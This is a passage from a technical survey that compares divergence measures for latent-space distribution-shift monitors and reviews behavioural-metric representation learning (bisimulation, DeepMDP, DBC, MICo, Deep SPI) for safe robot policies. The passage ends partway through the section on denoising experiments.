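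The argument is weaker for a monitor, because an infinite KL still triggers an alarm, although infinite values cannot be used to rank alarms. Encoders that output Gaussians also avoid infinite values, since a Gaussian gives some probability to every state, but KL remains extremely sensitive when the distributions are narrow. When both Gaussians have standard deviation $\sigma$, KL reduces to $(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2/2\sigma^2$. Two beliefs with means 0.05 apart are 0.5 nats apart if $\sigma=0.05$ and 50 nats apart if $\sigma=0.005$, while $W_2$ is 0.05 in both cases. *Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein KL Divergences* (2026) modifies KL to account for the geometry of the state space, which removes this breakdown at low noise, but its tests cover only linear systems with quadratic costs.

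*Mind Dreamer* uses the same equal-variance formula when it treats accumulated KL as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the running example, the formula gives 0.18 nats instead of 0.71 because it leaves out the difference in spread, which accounts for most of the divergence.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions stays finite and reflects how far apart they are, even when they don't overlap, because it uses a ground metric rather than comparing densities alone. This makes it unreliable when distances in latent space aren't meaningful. An encoder may place a scene unlike anything in its training data almost anywhere in that space, and the distance to it will look as precise as any other.

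### Where the other measures are stronger

Total variation limits the probability of every event, with no smoothness assumption and no margin:

$$P(\text{unsafe})\le Q(\text{unsafe})+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

In case A this gives a limit of 1%, which equals the failure rate and is slightly better than the 1.25% from $W_1$. In case B the limit is 100%, although the system never fails. Total variation therefore suits faults that occasionally corrupt an image, but it is useless for a slightly miscalibrated sensor.

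Unlike the Wasserstein distance, KL, JS, total variation and the Mahalanobis distance do not depend on the units of the latent space. They may therefore make it easier to compare two separately trained encoders.

KL is the easiest to train with. Let $P$ be the real distribution and $Q$ a model. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ln p]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln q]$$

and only the last term depends on the model. Minimizing KL therefore means maximizing the average log-probability that the model gives to recorded data, which requires no knowledge of $p$. KL also adds up over time. The divergence between two distributions over whole runs is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so a model that is off by 0.0001 nats per step is off by 0.02 nats after 200 steps.

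Errors measured in Wasserstein distance can instead compound with each step. Wang and colleagues bound the error after $H$ steps by a one-step error times $1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. With $L=1.1$, the bound is about 16 times the one-step error after 10 steps and about 1,160 times after 50.

Several inequalities connect the measures. Pinsker's inequality converts KL into total variation:

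$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

Pinsker's inequality holds for the KL divergence in either direction, so the smaller of the two gives the tighter bound on total variation. For the two Gaussians, a KL of 0.30 nats bounds the total variation at 0.39, and the true value is 0.31. For the 200-step model, a KL of 0.02 nats over the whole run means that the probability of any event during the run, including a collision at any moment, is within 10 percentage points of the model's prediction. This is a strict requirement, because it allows an average of only 0.0001 nats per step. If the model's only fault is a misplaced Gaussian mean, the mean can be off by at most 1.4% of the noise's standard deviation at each step.

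If no two states are more than $D$ apart, then

$$W_1(P,Q)\le D\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

because a plan can leave the shared probability where it is and move only the rest, and no part of it travels farther than $D$. On a line segment of length 5, case A meets this limit exactly: 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Case B shows that the reverse fails, since a $W_1$ of 0.05 occurs together with a total variation of 1. A reverse inequality exists only when different states are always at least some distance apart, as they are for a world model with discrete categories.

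For a Gaussian reference $Q$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, Talagrand's inequality also gives $W_2^2\le 2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$. In the running example, this bounds $W_2$ by 0.60, compared with the true value of 0.5. A small KL divergence is therefore the strongest of the three conditions, since it implies a small total variation distance and, for such a reference, a small Wasserstein distance. A small Wasserstein distance does not imply that either of the others is small.

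### Estimating a distance from samples

A monitor has to estimate all of these divergences from a limited number of latent states. For KL, JS and total variation, an engineer first has to sort the states into histogram bins or fit densities, because two batches of continuous states have no points in common and would always appear completely separate. The result depends on how the engineer chooses the bins or fits the densities.

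The Wasserstein distance works directly on samples, but it needs many of them. In $d > 2$ dimensions, the error of an estimated $W_1$ shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ with the number of samples $n$. Halving the error takes 8 times as many samples in three dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. If the latent states lie close to a surface of lower dimension, the rate depends on the dimension of that surface instead. For MMD with a bounded kernel, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

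In a large latent space, the estimated Wasserstein distance is also far too high. If the simulated car's 544 latent coordinates were independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1, any two states would lie about 33 apart. Two batches of 100 safe states would then have an estimated $W_2$ of about 31, although the true distance is zero. Shifting one of the distributions by 5 units would raise the estimate by only about 0.4. A threshold set from other safe batches of the same size can correct for much of this bias, but the raw estimate is too large to give a useful limit on risk.

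MMD converges faster but can still miss some changes. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix* (2025) ranks MMD and energy distance as the most reliable measures for detecting departures from a Gaussian in high dimensions, and finds that $W_2$ requires too much computation as the dimension grows. Energy distance is related to MMD but uses plain distances, so it has no bandwidth to choose. In the same paper's tests, MMD with the chosen bandwidth failed to detect a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, while energy distance and the Wasserstein distances detected it.

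Computing time is another obstacle. According to Zhu and colleagues, finding the exact transport plan between two sets of $N$ samples takes time proportional to $N^3\log N$. Entropic regularization makes the problem easier by penalizing plans that match states too sharply:

$$W_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_{\Gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\Gamma}\big[d(x,y)^p\big]+\varepsilon\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Gamma\,\|\,P\otimes Q)\Big)$$

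The minimum is over all couplings $\Gamma$ of $P$ and $Q$, and $P\otimes Q$ is the plan that distributes the probability from every state in the same proportions, given by $Q$. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix, and each pass takes time proportional to $N^2$. A large $\varepsilon$ makes the algorithm faster and the estimate more stable, but it spreads out the plan until it no longer reflects the distances between states. A very small $\varepsilon$ makes the algorithm slow and numerically unstable.

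The penalty also gives a distribution a non-zero distance from itself. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this:

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=W_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\big(W_\varepsilon(P,P)+W_\varepsilon(Q,Q)\big)$$

The correction helps training, because without it training would keep changing the distributions after they already match. But it is a drawback for a safety guarantee, because the corrected cost can be below the true transport cost between the samples. The uncorrected cost never is, since the KL term it adds cannot be negative.

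The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the need for a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. It projects all the states onto a random direction, computes the Wasserstein distance on that line, and averages the result over many directions. On a line, the best transport plan pairs the two sets of values in sorted order, so sorting is enough to find it. For $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions and $L$ directions, the running time is proportional to $LdN+LN\log N$.

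The sliced Wasserstein distance gives a much weaker signal than the ordinary one because a random direction captures on average only $1/d$ of a squared shift. For example, a shift of 5 units in 544 dimensions has a sliced $W_2$ of 5/√544, or about 0.21. The sliced distance is always below the ordinary one, so it cannot serve as an upper limit in the risk bounds.

*Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) simplifies the calculation further for heart scans by computing $W_1$ for each feature separately and averaging the results. This average cannot detect a change that is only in how features vary together. For example, if a robot's two arms began to reach for the same place at the same time, but each kept to its usual range, every separate $W_1$ could still be zero.

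### What encoders and world models train on

The choice of divergence also shapes the latent space. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder that maps each input to a Gaussian in latent space and a decoder that reconstructs the input. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence from each input's Gaussian to a standard Gaussian. For a latent coordinate with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, this penalty is $\tfrac12(m^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2)$. Because the penalty applies to each input separately, it pulls the Gaussians of different inputs toward the same one and makes them harder to tell apart.

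Wasserstein autoencoders constrain only the combined distribution of all encoded images. The Wasserstein distance in their loss is between the training images and the decoder's output, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains. In the latent space, the usual penalty is MMD or a classifier trained to distinguish encoded images from Gaussian samples. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) describes a variant that instead uses a sliced Wasserstein distance to match its latent states to a uniform distribution.

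Since no penalty applies to individual images, the encoder can be deterministic. *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025) uses a Wasserstein autoencoder for that reason. A VAE needs several random draws to produce a stable anomaly score, while a deterministic encoder gives the same score every time. However, a deterministic encoder cannot represent uncertainty about a single moment.

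World models in the Dreamer family rely on KL. Let $p_t$ be the predicted distribution over the next latent state and $q_t$ the encoder's corrected one. *NashDreamer* (2026) writes out the two losses that DreamerV3 uses:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{dyn}}_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{sg}(q_t)\,\|\,p_t),\qquad \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{enc}}_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_t))$$

$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{dyn}}$ and $\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{enc}}$ have the same value. The stop-gradient operator sg freezes one side of each, so $\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{dyn}}$ trains the predictor to match the encoder and $\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{enc}}$ keeps the encoder predictable. The belief network of Avalos and colleagues also trains on KL, as a proxy for a Wasserstein distance.

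A more recent approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), drops the decoder and learns to give similar latent states, or embeddings, to different views of the same image, such as two random crops. That objective alone allows collapse, where the encoder maps every image to the same point. Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025) prevents this with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings toward a standard Gaussian. SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and measures how far each projection is from a one-dimensional Gaussian. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses SIGReg to train a world model directly from pixels.

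Zimmermann and colleagues proved that SIGReg, averaged over all directions, is a squared MMD with a particular heavy-tailed kernel, which becomes wider as the dimension grows. Other versions use the other divergences. The penalty in *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) is

$$\frac{1}{2d}\left(\|\mu\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-d-\ln\det\Sigma\right)$$

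which is the KL divergence from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to a standard one, divided by $d$. If the embeddings collapse in any direction, $\ln\det\Sigma$ tends to minus infinity and the penalty becomes infinite. Here the behaviour that makes KL awkward for comparing separate distributions is exactly what the designer wants.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Most of the direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 measure how accurately a linear classifier can recognize images from the embeddings, so they bear only indirectly on safety. In these comparisons, accuracy differs little between divergences and more between ways of estimating them.

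Zimmermann and colleagues compared MMD with a related kernel measure on a ten-class image set, with and without slicing. All the variants reached between 90.25% and 91.90% accuracy. *VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) compared SIGReg with a sliced Wasserstein distance. On galaxy images, accuracy was 80.50% with SIGReg and 80.60% with the Wasserstein distance. On a set of photographs with many rare classes, it was 32.00% and 31.85%, respectively.

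The number of random directions mattered more. Cutting it from 1,024 to 128 on a single processor lowered SIGReg's result by 13.88 percentage points and the sliced Wasserstein distance's by only 2.21. Wu and colleagues also found that SIGReg's gradient vanishes when the embeddings have collapsed. Their own method, which combines a sliced $W_2$ with a separate penalty on the variance, keeps a strong gradient in that case. It reached 35.14% on the photographs once they increased the weight of its Wasserstein term.

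Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested whether SIGReg detects partial collapse. They confined batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates to fewer dimensions, then adjusted the embeddings to minimize SIGReg. SIGReg missed the collapse in every batch that spanned only 48 dimensions and in 90% of those that spanned 32. Larger batches improved detection, but more random directions did not. A penalty based on $W_2$ detected the collapse in every batch that SIGReg had missed. This penalty compares the inner products between pairs of embedding directions, which are single numbers, so it avoids the high-dimensional estimation problem.

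When Das and Chaudhari trained encoders on 100 classes of photographs, SIGReg reached 78.92% accuracy. Using $W_2$ to match the embeddings' lengths and directions to those of a Gaussian, with an MMD penalty to make lengths and directions independent, gave 79.98%. Dropping the independence penalty raised accuracy to 81.00%, although it left the embeddings farther from a true Gaussian. About half of the improvement over SIGReg therefore came from relaxing the Gaussian target rather than from better measuring the distance to it.

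Their final method can be used for monitoring because images that poorly resemble the training data tend to get short embeddings. The Gaussian target fixes in advance what share of familiar images should have embeddings below any given length, so the alarm threshold needs no calibration data. Das and Chaudhari report detection scores (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.99 on heavily pixelated images and 0.80 to 0.95 on images from other domains, such as galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. The method missed mild blur and changes in contrast because training had taught the encoder to ignore them. It might miss a slightly dirty lens for the same reason.

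Two comparisons outside image classification favoured simpler measures. *RADAR* (Cadet, Nowak and Chin, 2026) compares distributions of 24 geometric features computed from a model's internal layers to predict which extra training data would improve the model. It tested KL between fitted mixtures of Gaussians, a Sinkhorn divergence, a sliced Wasserstein distance and MMD. Only KL worked reliably for both images and text, though the Sinkhorn divergence was competitive for text. Fitting mixtures first guarantees that the distributions overlap, which removes the main objection to KL. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares a robot's current embeddings with those from successful runs and reports that the Mahalanobis distance was the most stable of the scores tested.

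The Wasserstein distance is better at showing what has changed. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) attributes the distance to individual input features, and this method consistently ranked first at recovering known shifts between datasets. A classifier trained to separate the datasets did much worse, because the features that best separate two distributions may not be the ones along which the probability moved.

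An older experiment did measure a safety outcome. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) trained an agent in a grid world and penalized it for acting differently from a second agent that had learned to avoid side effects. The difference was measured with JS in some runs and a Wasserstein distance in others. When the task was to remove unwanted cells from an otherwise static grid, the two measures worked about equally well.

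| Measure | Case A | Case B | When distributions do not overlap | Limit on the rise in any event's probability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, from $P$ to $Q$ | infinite | infinite | infinite | √(KL/2) | needs densities; explodes at low noise |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.003 | 0.69 | always ln 2 | √(2 JS) | needs densities or a trained classifier |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 | always 1 | the total variation itself | needs densities; reacts fully to tiny shifts |
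| MMD, bandwidth 1 | 0.014 | 0.050 | grows, then levels off | none in general | choice of kernel and bandwidth |
| Mahalanobis | undefined, as the reference has no spread | undefined | grows with distance | none in general | uses only the reference's mean and covariance |
| $W_1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | grows with distance | needs a margin around the hazard | ground metric; many samples in high dimensions |
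| $W_2$ | 0.5 | 0.05 | grows with distance | needs a margin around the hazard | same as $W_1$ |
| Sinkhorn divergence | near the Wasserstein cost for small $\varepsilon$ | near the Wasserstein cost for small $\varepsilon$ | grows with distance | none, as it can fall below the true cost | choice of $\varepsilon$ |
| Sliced Wasserstein | same as Wasserstein on a line | same as Wasserstein on a line | grows with distance | none, as it is a lower bound | weak signal in high dimensions |

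## How can a representation be trained so that its distances reflect behaviour?

The bounds on risk require a latent space in which nearby states have similar futures, and many common training methods do not provide one. An encoder that learns to reconstruct camera images arranges them largely by appearance. For a delivery robot, a wet floor may look almost the same as a dry one, with only a faint sheen that changes few pixels. The two scenes may therefore be close together in latent space, although the robot is far more likely to fall on the wet floor. A new poster on the wall changes many pixels and may move the latent state a long way, although it has no effect on how the robot drives.

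Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, have a distance that ignores appearance and compares what happens next.

### The bisimulation metric

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the video game Asteroids, in which the colours of the asteroids vary at random without affecting play. Screens that differ only in those colours are bisimilar. However, the definition does not measure how similar two states are. If the chance of falling were 10% on one floor and 10.01% on another, the two would count as no more alike than any other pair that is not bisimilar.

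In 2004 Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. In its usual form, the bisimulation metric $d$ satisfies

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big(|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_1^{d}\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution over next states. The superscript on $W_1^d$ means that the ground metric is $d$ itself, so the definition is circular, but it has exactly one solution. If we start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to that solution.

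In a small example, the delivery robot receives a reward of 1 per step while upright and 0 once it has fallen, and it never gets up. It falls with probability 0.1 per step on the dry floor and 0.5 on the wet floor. It has only one action, and $\gamma=0.9$. All distances start at zero. After one round, both floors are at distance 1 from the fallen state, because the rewards differ by 1, but dry and wet are still at distance 0 from each other. The second round takes into account the different chances of falling. The best plan matches 0.5 of the probability on the dry floor with the 0.5 on the wet floor, and 0.1 of the probability of falling in each case. The remaining 0.4 must move from "dry" to "fallen", a distance of 1, so the distance between dry and wet becomes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The next round raises it to 0.81.

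At the fixed point, the distance from dry to fallen solves $d = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9\,d$, which gives 5.26. The same reasoning gives 1.82 for the distance from wet to fallen. The distance from dry to wet solves $d = 0.9\,(0.5\,d + 0.4 \times 5.26)$, which gives 3.45.

These distances equal the differences in value between the states. A state's value is the discounted sum of rewards the robot can expect from there on (5.26 on the dry floor, 1.82 on the wet one and 0 after a fall). In general, the metric can be larger than the difference in value, since two states can have the same value but different sequences of rewards, but it is never smaller than the difference in the best achievable values. Best achievable value therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in this metric, which supplies the constant missing from the earlier bound on expected cost.

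Computing the metric exactly requires known transition probabilities and, in every round, solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. This is infeasible for camera images. The metric also takes the maximum over actions, so a single action that no sensible policy would choose can push two states far apart. Many later methods therefore average over the actions of the current policy, the robot's rule for choosing what to do. This version is easier to estimate, but it holds only for that policy. If the robot never turns toward a stairwell, the distance between a corridor with a stairwell and one without can be zero.

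### Learning to predict in latent space

DeepMDP never computes the metric. It trains an encoder $\phi$ together with a latent reward model $\bar R$ and a latent transition model $\bar P$, and minimizes two errors:

$$L_R=\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\mathbb{E}\;W_1\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big)$$

$\phi P$ is the distribution of the encoded outcome after a real step in the environment. If two situations share a latent state, the models predict the same future for both. When both errors are zero everywhere, those predictions are correct, so the two situations have the same rewards and the same latent futures.

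Covering latent states that are close but distinct takes smooth models. Let $K_R$ and $K_P$ be the Lipschitz constants of the latent reward and transition models, with $\gamma K_P<1$, and let $K_V=K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$. Gelada and colleagues prove that, for policies that vary smoothly enough over the latent space, the values of any two situations satisfy

$$|Q(s_1,a)-Q(s_2,a)|\le K_V\,\|\phi(s_1)-\phi(s_2)\|+2\,\frac{L_R^\infty+\gamma K_V L_P^\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

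where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the policy, and the superscript $\infty$ marks the largest error over all states and actions. How much the second term matters depends heavily on the discount factor. Take $K_R=K_P=1$, a reward error of 0.01, a transition error of 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1. For $\gamma=0.9$ the term is 0.38 on a scale of values that runs to 10. For $\gamma=0.99$ it is about 22 on a scale that runs to 100.

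The theorem also guarantees only that a small latent distance implies a small difference in value. The encoder can still place situations with identical futures far apart, so a monitor built on such a space can raise false alarms even with perfect models.

Nobody can measure the largest error over all states, so Gelada and colleagues prove a second version that uses average errors over the states a policy visits. Its error term is

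$$\frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)}+\frac{1}{\xi(s_2)}\right)$$

where $\xi(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$. For a state that comes up once in 10,000 steps, the factor in brackets exceeds 10,000. The states just before an accident are usually rare, so the guarantee is weakest where a safety engineer needs it most.

The experiments support learning by prediction. In a toy world where an agent runs around a ring-shaped track, the encoder took 32-by-32-pixel images and recovered the agent's position in two latent coordinates. With four identical tracks, it mapped corresponding points on all four to nearly the same place. An autoencoder, trained to reconstruct the images, produced less meaningful arrangements in both cases. On 60 Atari games, adding the two losses to an existing learning algorithm raised its scores fairly consistently. Predicting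 the next latent state helped more than reconstructing the current image or predicting the next image.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the Wasserstein distance itself. Gelada and colleagues treated the transitions as deterministic, so $W_1$ was just the distance between two points. They also found that training tends to get stuck early, because an encoder that maps everything to zero makes the transition loss vanish, and only the reward loss moves the encoder away from this solution. If a robot rarely received reward, little would prevent this collapse.

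### Fitting the metric directly

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which dates from 2020, makes latent distances imitate the policy-dependent metric. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, set out its loss. The program draws two recorded observations $x_1$ and $x_2$, with their actions and rewards, and minimizes

$$\Big(\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_1-|r_1-r_2|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P_1,\hat P_2\big)\Big)^2$$

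where $\hat P_1$ and $\hat P_2$ are the Gaussians that a learned transition model predicts for the two next latent states. The method uses $W_2$ instead of $W_1$ because of its closed form for Gaussians. Unlike DeepMDP, DBC pushes in both directions. It penalizes situations that are too close for their difference in behaviour, and also those that are too far apart.

This loss only approximates the metric. $W_2$ is never smaller than $W_1$, so the target tends to be too large when the next state is uncertain. The loss also compares rewards recorded from single actions, whereas the metric compares expected rewards. If a policy chooses with equal probability between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 1, two recordings of the same state differ in reward by 0.5 on average. A later method, RAP, removes this error by estimating the variance of the rewards and subtracting it.

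The published code departs further from the formula. Luo and colleagues report that it computes $\sqrt{(\Delta\mu)^2+(\Delta\sigma)^2}$ for each latent coordinate and averages the results, where $\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta\sigma$ are the differences in mean and standard deviation. With 100 coordinates, the true $W_2$ is 5 whether one coordinate shifts by 5 or all of them shift by 0.5, but the code gives 0.05 for the single shift and 0.5 for the shared one. It is therefore ten times less sensitive to a change concentrated in one coordinate than to an equally large change spread across all of them, and a single coordinate might well encode an approaching obstacle.

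MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings", avoids both the Gaussian assumption and the search for the best transport plan. It replaces the Wasserstein term with the average distance between two next states drawn independently:

$$u(x_1,x_2)=|R^\pi(x_1)-R^\pi(x_2)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(x_1',x_2')\big]$$

The program can take the two next states from its recordings, so it needs no transition model. However, a state can then have a nonzero distance from itself. Two copies of the robot on the same dry floor have the same chance of falling, but when their next states are drawn independently, one sometimes falls while the other stays up. The table shows the results for the example.

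| Pair of states | Difference in value | Bisimulation metric | MICo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and fallen | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Wet and fallen | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Dry and wet | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.72 |
| Dry and dry | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Wet and wet | 0 | 0 | 1.06 |

By this measure, the dry floor is almost as far from itself as from the wet floor. A monitor would need each state's usual self-distance to interpret a reading. The problem disappears when both the world and the policy are deterministic, because only one coupling is then possible. MICo's latent space does partly separate self-distance from the difference between states. Its learned distance is half the sum of the squared lengths of the two latent vectors plus a term for the angle between them, so a vector's length encodes the self-distance.

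### A latent model that a program can verify

A continuous latent space is hard to search exhaustively. If there are finitely many latent states and their transition probabilities are known, a program called a model checker can compute the exact probability that the system reaches a failure. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) used a variational autoencoder that takes a policy trained by any method and learns a discrete latent model, along with a simplified, "distilled" policy that runs on it.

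The autoencoder in that approach tended to collapse to a single latent state, and preventing this took several training phases and careful tuning. It also trained on a KL-based stand-in for the losses in the guarantee. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) replaced the objective with an optimal transport problem. Training minimizes the Wasserstein distance between two collections of transitions, where each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The original policy produces the first collection in the real environment. The latent model produces the second by running the distilled policy and decoding the latent states.

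As in other Wasserstein autoencoders, the encoder is constrained only to make its latent transitions, pooled over the real data, match the latent model's long-run distribution of transitions. The training loss therefore adds two Wasserstein penalties to the error in reconstructing each transition. One is the distance between these two distributions, and the other is the transition loss $L_P$. Separate networks estimate the two penalties using the dual form of the Wasserstein distance. Distillation was up to ten times faster than with the earlier method, and the distilled policies performed as well as the originals and sometimes better.

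The guarantee uses the same two losses as DeepMDP. Averaged over the states that the distilled policy visits, the bisimulation distance between a real state and its latent counterpart is at most

$$\frac{L_R+\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

An engineer can estimate both losses from recorded transitions. The resulting guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds up to a small error $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) restates a version for rewards between −½ and ½, in which the true losses exceed the measured ones by less than $\varepsilon$ if the number of transitions $T$ is at least $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 95% confidence, that is about 37,000 transitions.

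An accuracy of 0.01 is too coarse for estimating a probability of failure. When only failure matters, the reward loss drops out and the average error in the discounted failure probability is at most $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_P=0.01$, this bound is 0.99, which barely constrains a probability. To know the probability to within 0.05, $L_P$ has to be about 0.0005, and confirming so small a loss takes around 15 million transitions. A simulator can supply them, but a real robot that takes ten steps per second would need more than two weeks of uninterrupted driving.

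Randomness in the environment also inflates the measurable proxy for $L_P$, which is the probability that a next state drawn from the model differs from the one observed. If the environment moves to one of two latent states with equal probability, a perfect model scores 0.5 even though its true loss is zero. The certificate is therefore useful mainly for nearly deterministic systems.

To demonstrate the approach, the 2023 paper verified time-to-failure properties on the learned models. The quantity of interest is

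$$V^{\text{fail}}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,t^*}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the system fails}\}\big]$$

where $t^*$ is the time of the first failure. It combines how likely a failure is with how soon it comes. For $\gamma=0.99$, a failure that is certain to occur after 100 steps scores 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of failing at once. A designer who cares about the two cases differently would have to set $\gamma$ close to 1, which loosens the bound, or check a property with a fixed time limit.

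These results assume that every real state carries labels, such as "failed", and that the encoder preserves them, so two states with different labels never share a latent state. This assumption matters especially for safety because the hazard enters the model through a label, and the reward does not have to reflect it.

### Changing the policy

All the guarantees so far compare a model with the world under a given policy. Once a robot learns a better policy, it visits other states, where the encoder and the model may be wrong. Deep SPI (safe policy improvement) deals with this problem. Here, "safe" means only that the new policy does not collect much less reward than the old one.

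A maze from the paper illustrates the danger. An agent enters the top corridor with probability 0.8 and the bottom one with probability 0.2. At the end of either corridor, moving right gives a reward of 1. Moving up gives about 5 in the top corridor and about −47 in the bottom one. An agent that always moves right gets the same reward in both, so the distance between the two ends is zero under its policy, and its experience gives an encoder no training signal to distinguish them. If the agent then discovers that moving up sometimes gives a higher reward and does so in both corridors, its expected return becomes negative.

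The remedy is to limit each change of policy. Let $D$ be the largest factor by which the new policy $\bar\pi$ raises the probability of any action, compared with the old policy $\pi_b$. If $D<1/\gamma$ and the encoder stays fixed during the update, Delgrange and colleagues prove that

$$\text{real improvement}\;\ge\;\text{improvement in the world model}-\zeta$$

$$\zeta=T_{\text{ep}}\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K_V L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

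where $T_{\text{ep}}$ is the average length of an episode, and both losses come from data that the old policy collected. Small prediction errors therefore guarantee that a gain in the model carries over to the world, provided that the policy moves slowly.

The conditions are severe. For $\gamma=0.99$, $D$ must stay below 1.0101, so if the old policy chose an action half the time, the new policy can choose it at most 50.5% of the time. Suppose $D=1.005$, episodes last 100 steps, $K_V=100$, the reward model is perfect and the transition loss is 0.0001. Then $\zeta$ is about 300, while an episode with rewards between 0 and 1 can earn at most 100. The theorem shows which losses to minimize and why updates should be small, but with such numbers it cannot certify an actual update.

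A companion theorem concerns the representation. Under the new policy, the values of two states differ by at most $K_V$ times their latent distance plus a tolerance $\varepsilon$, except with probability

$$\delta=\frac{4\,(L_R+\gamma K_V L_P)}{\varepsilon\,(1/D-\gamma)}$$

This avoids the division by $\xi(s)$ in DeepMDP's bound, which is undefined when single states have probability zero. However, the theorem may still not cover a dangerous state that the robot visits less often than $\delta$.

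In the maze, the resulting algorithm, Deep SPI, behaved as the theory predicts. Agents received images of the maze and had to learn both an encoder and a policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that also limits the size of updates, merged the two corridor ends in its representation and learned to always move right, with a return of about 4.8. Deep SPI represented the two ends separately and reached a return of about 8.

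Delgrange and colleagues also ran Deep SPI on 57 Atari games, made less predictable by repeating the previous action 30% of the time. It had higher aggregate scores than PPO alone and PPO with the DeepMDP losses. Its transition loss was on average 0.14 lower than DeepMDP's (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), while the reward losses did not differ significantly. A Deep SPI run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

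However, the theorem does not cover the Atari runs. They used $\gamma=0.99$ and a setting that discourages changes in an action's probability only once they exceed 10%, about ten times what the theorem allows. Deep SPI improves its policy with real experience and uses the world model mainly to shape the representation. A variant called DreamSPI learns its policy from imagined trajectories, so it more directly tests whether gains in the model also hold in the real environment. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the baselines.

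### Which part of the training does the work?

Papers on DBC, MICo and their successors argue that behavioural distances help an agent ignore distractions. Their experiments usually combine a metric loss with several other losses, use greyscale videos as backgrounds, and report only the agent's reward. Luo and colleagues set out to separate the effects of these losses.

The study compared five metric methods: DBC, a normalized version of DBC, MICo, RAP and SimSR, which measures the angle between latent vectors. The baselines were DeepMDP and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no extra loss for the representation. The tasks came from a suite of simulated robots; 20 tasks used direct measurements of the robot's state and 14 used images. Varying the type and strength of the distraction gave 370 configurations, with 12 training runs for each measurement-based configuration and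 5 for each image-based one.

The study also measured directly how well an encoder filters out noise. Let Pos be the average latent distance between two observations of the same underlying state with different noise, and Neg the average distance between two random observations. The denoising factor is

$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}}$$

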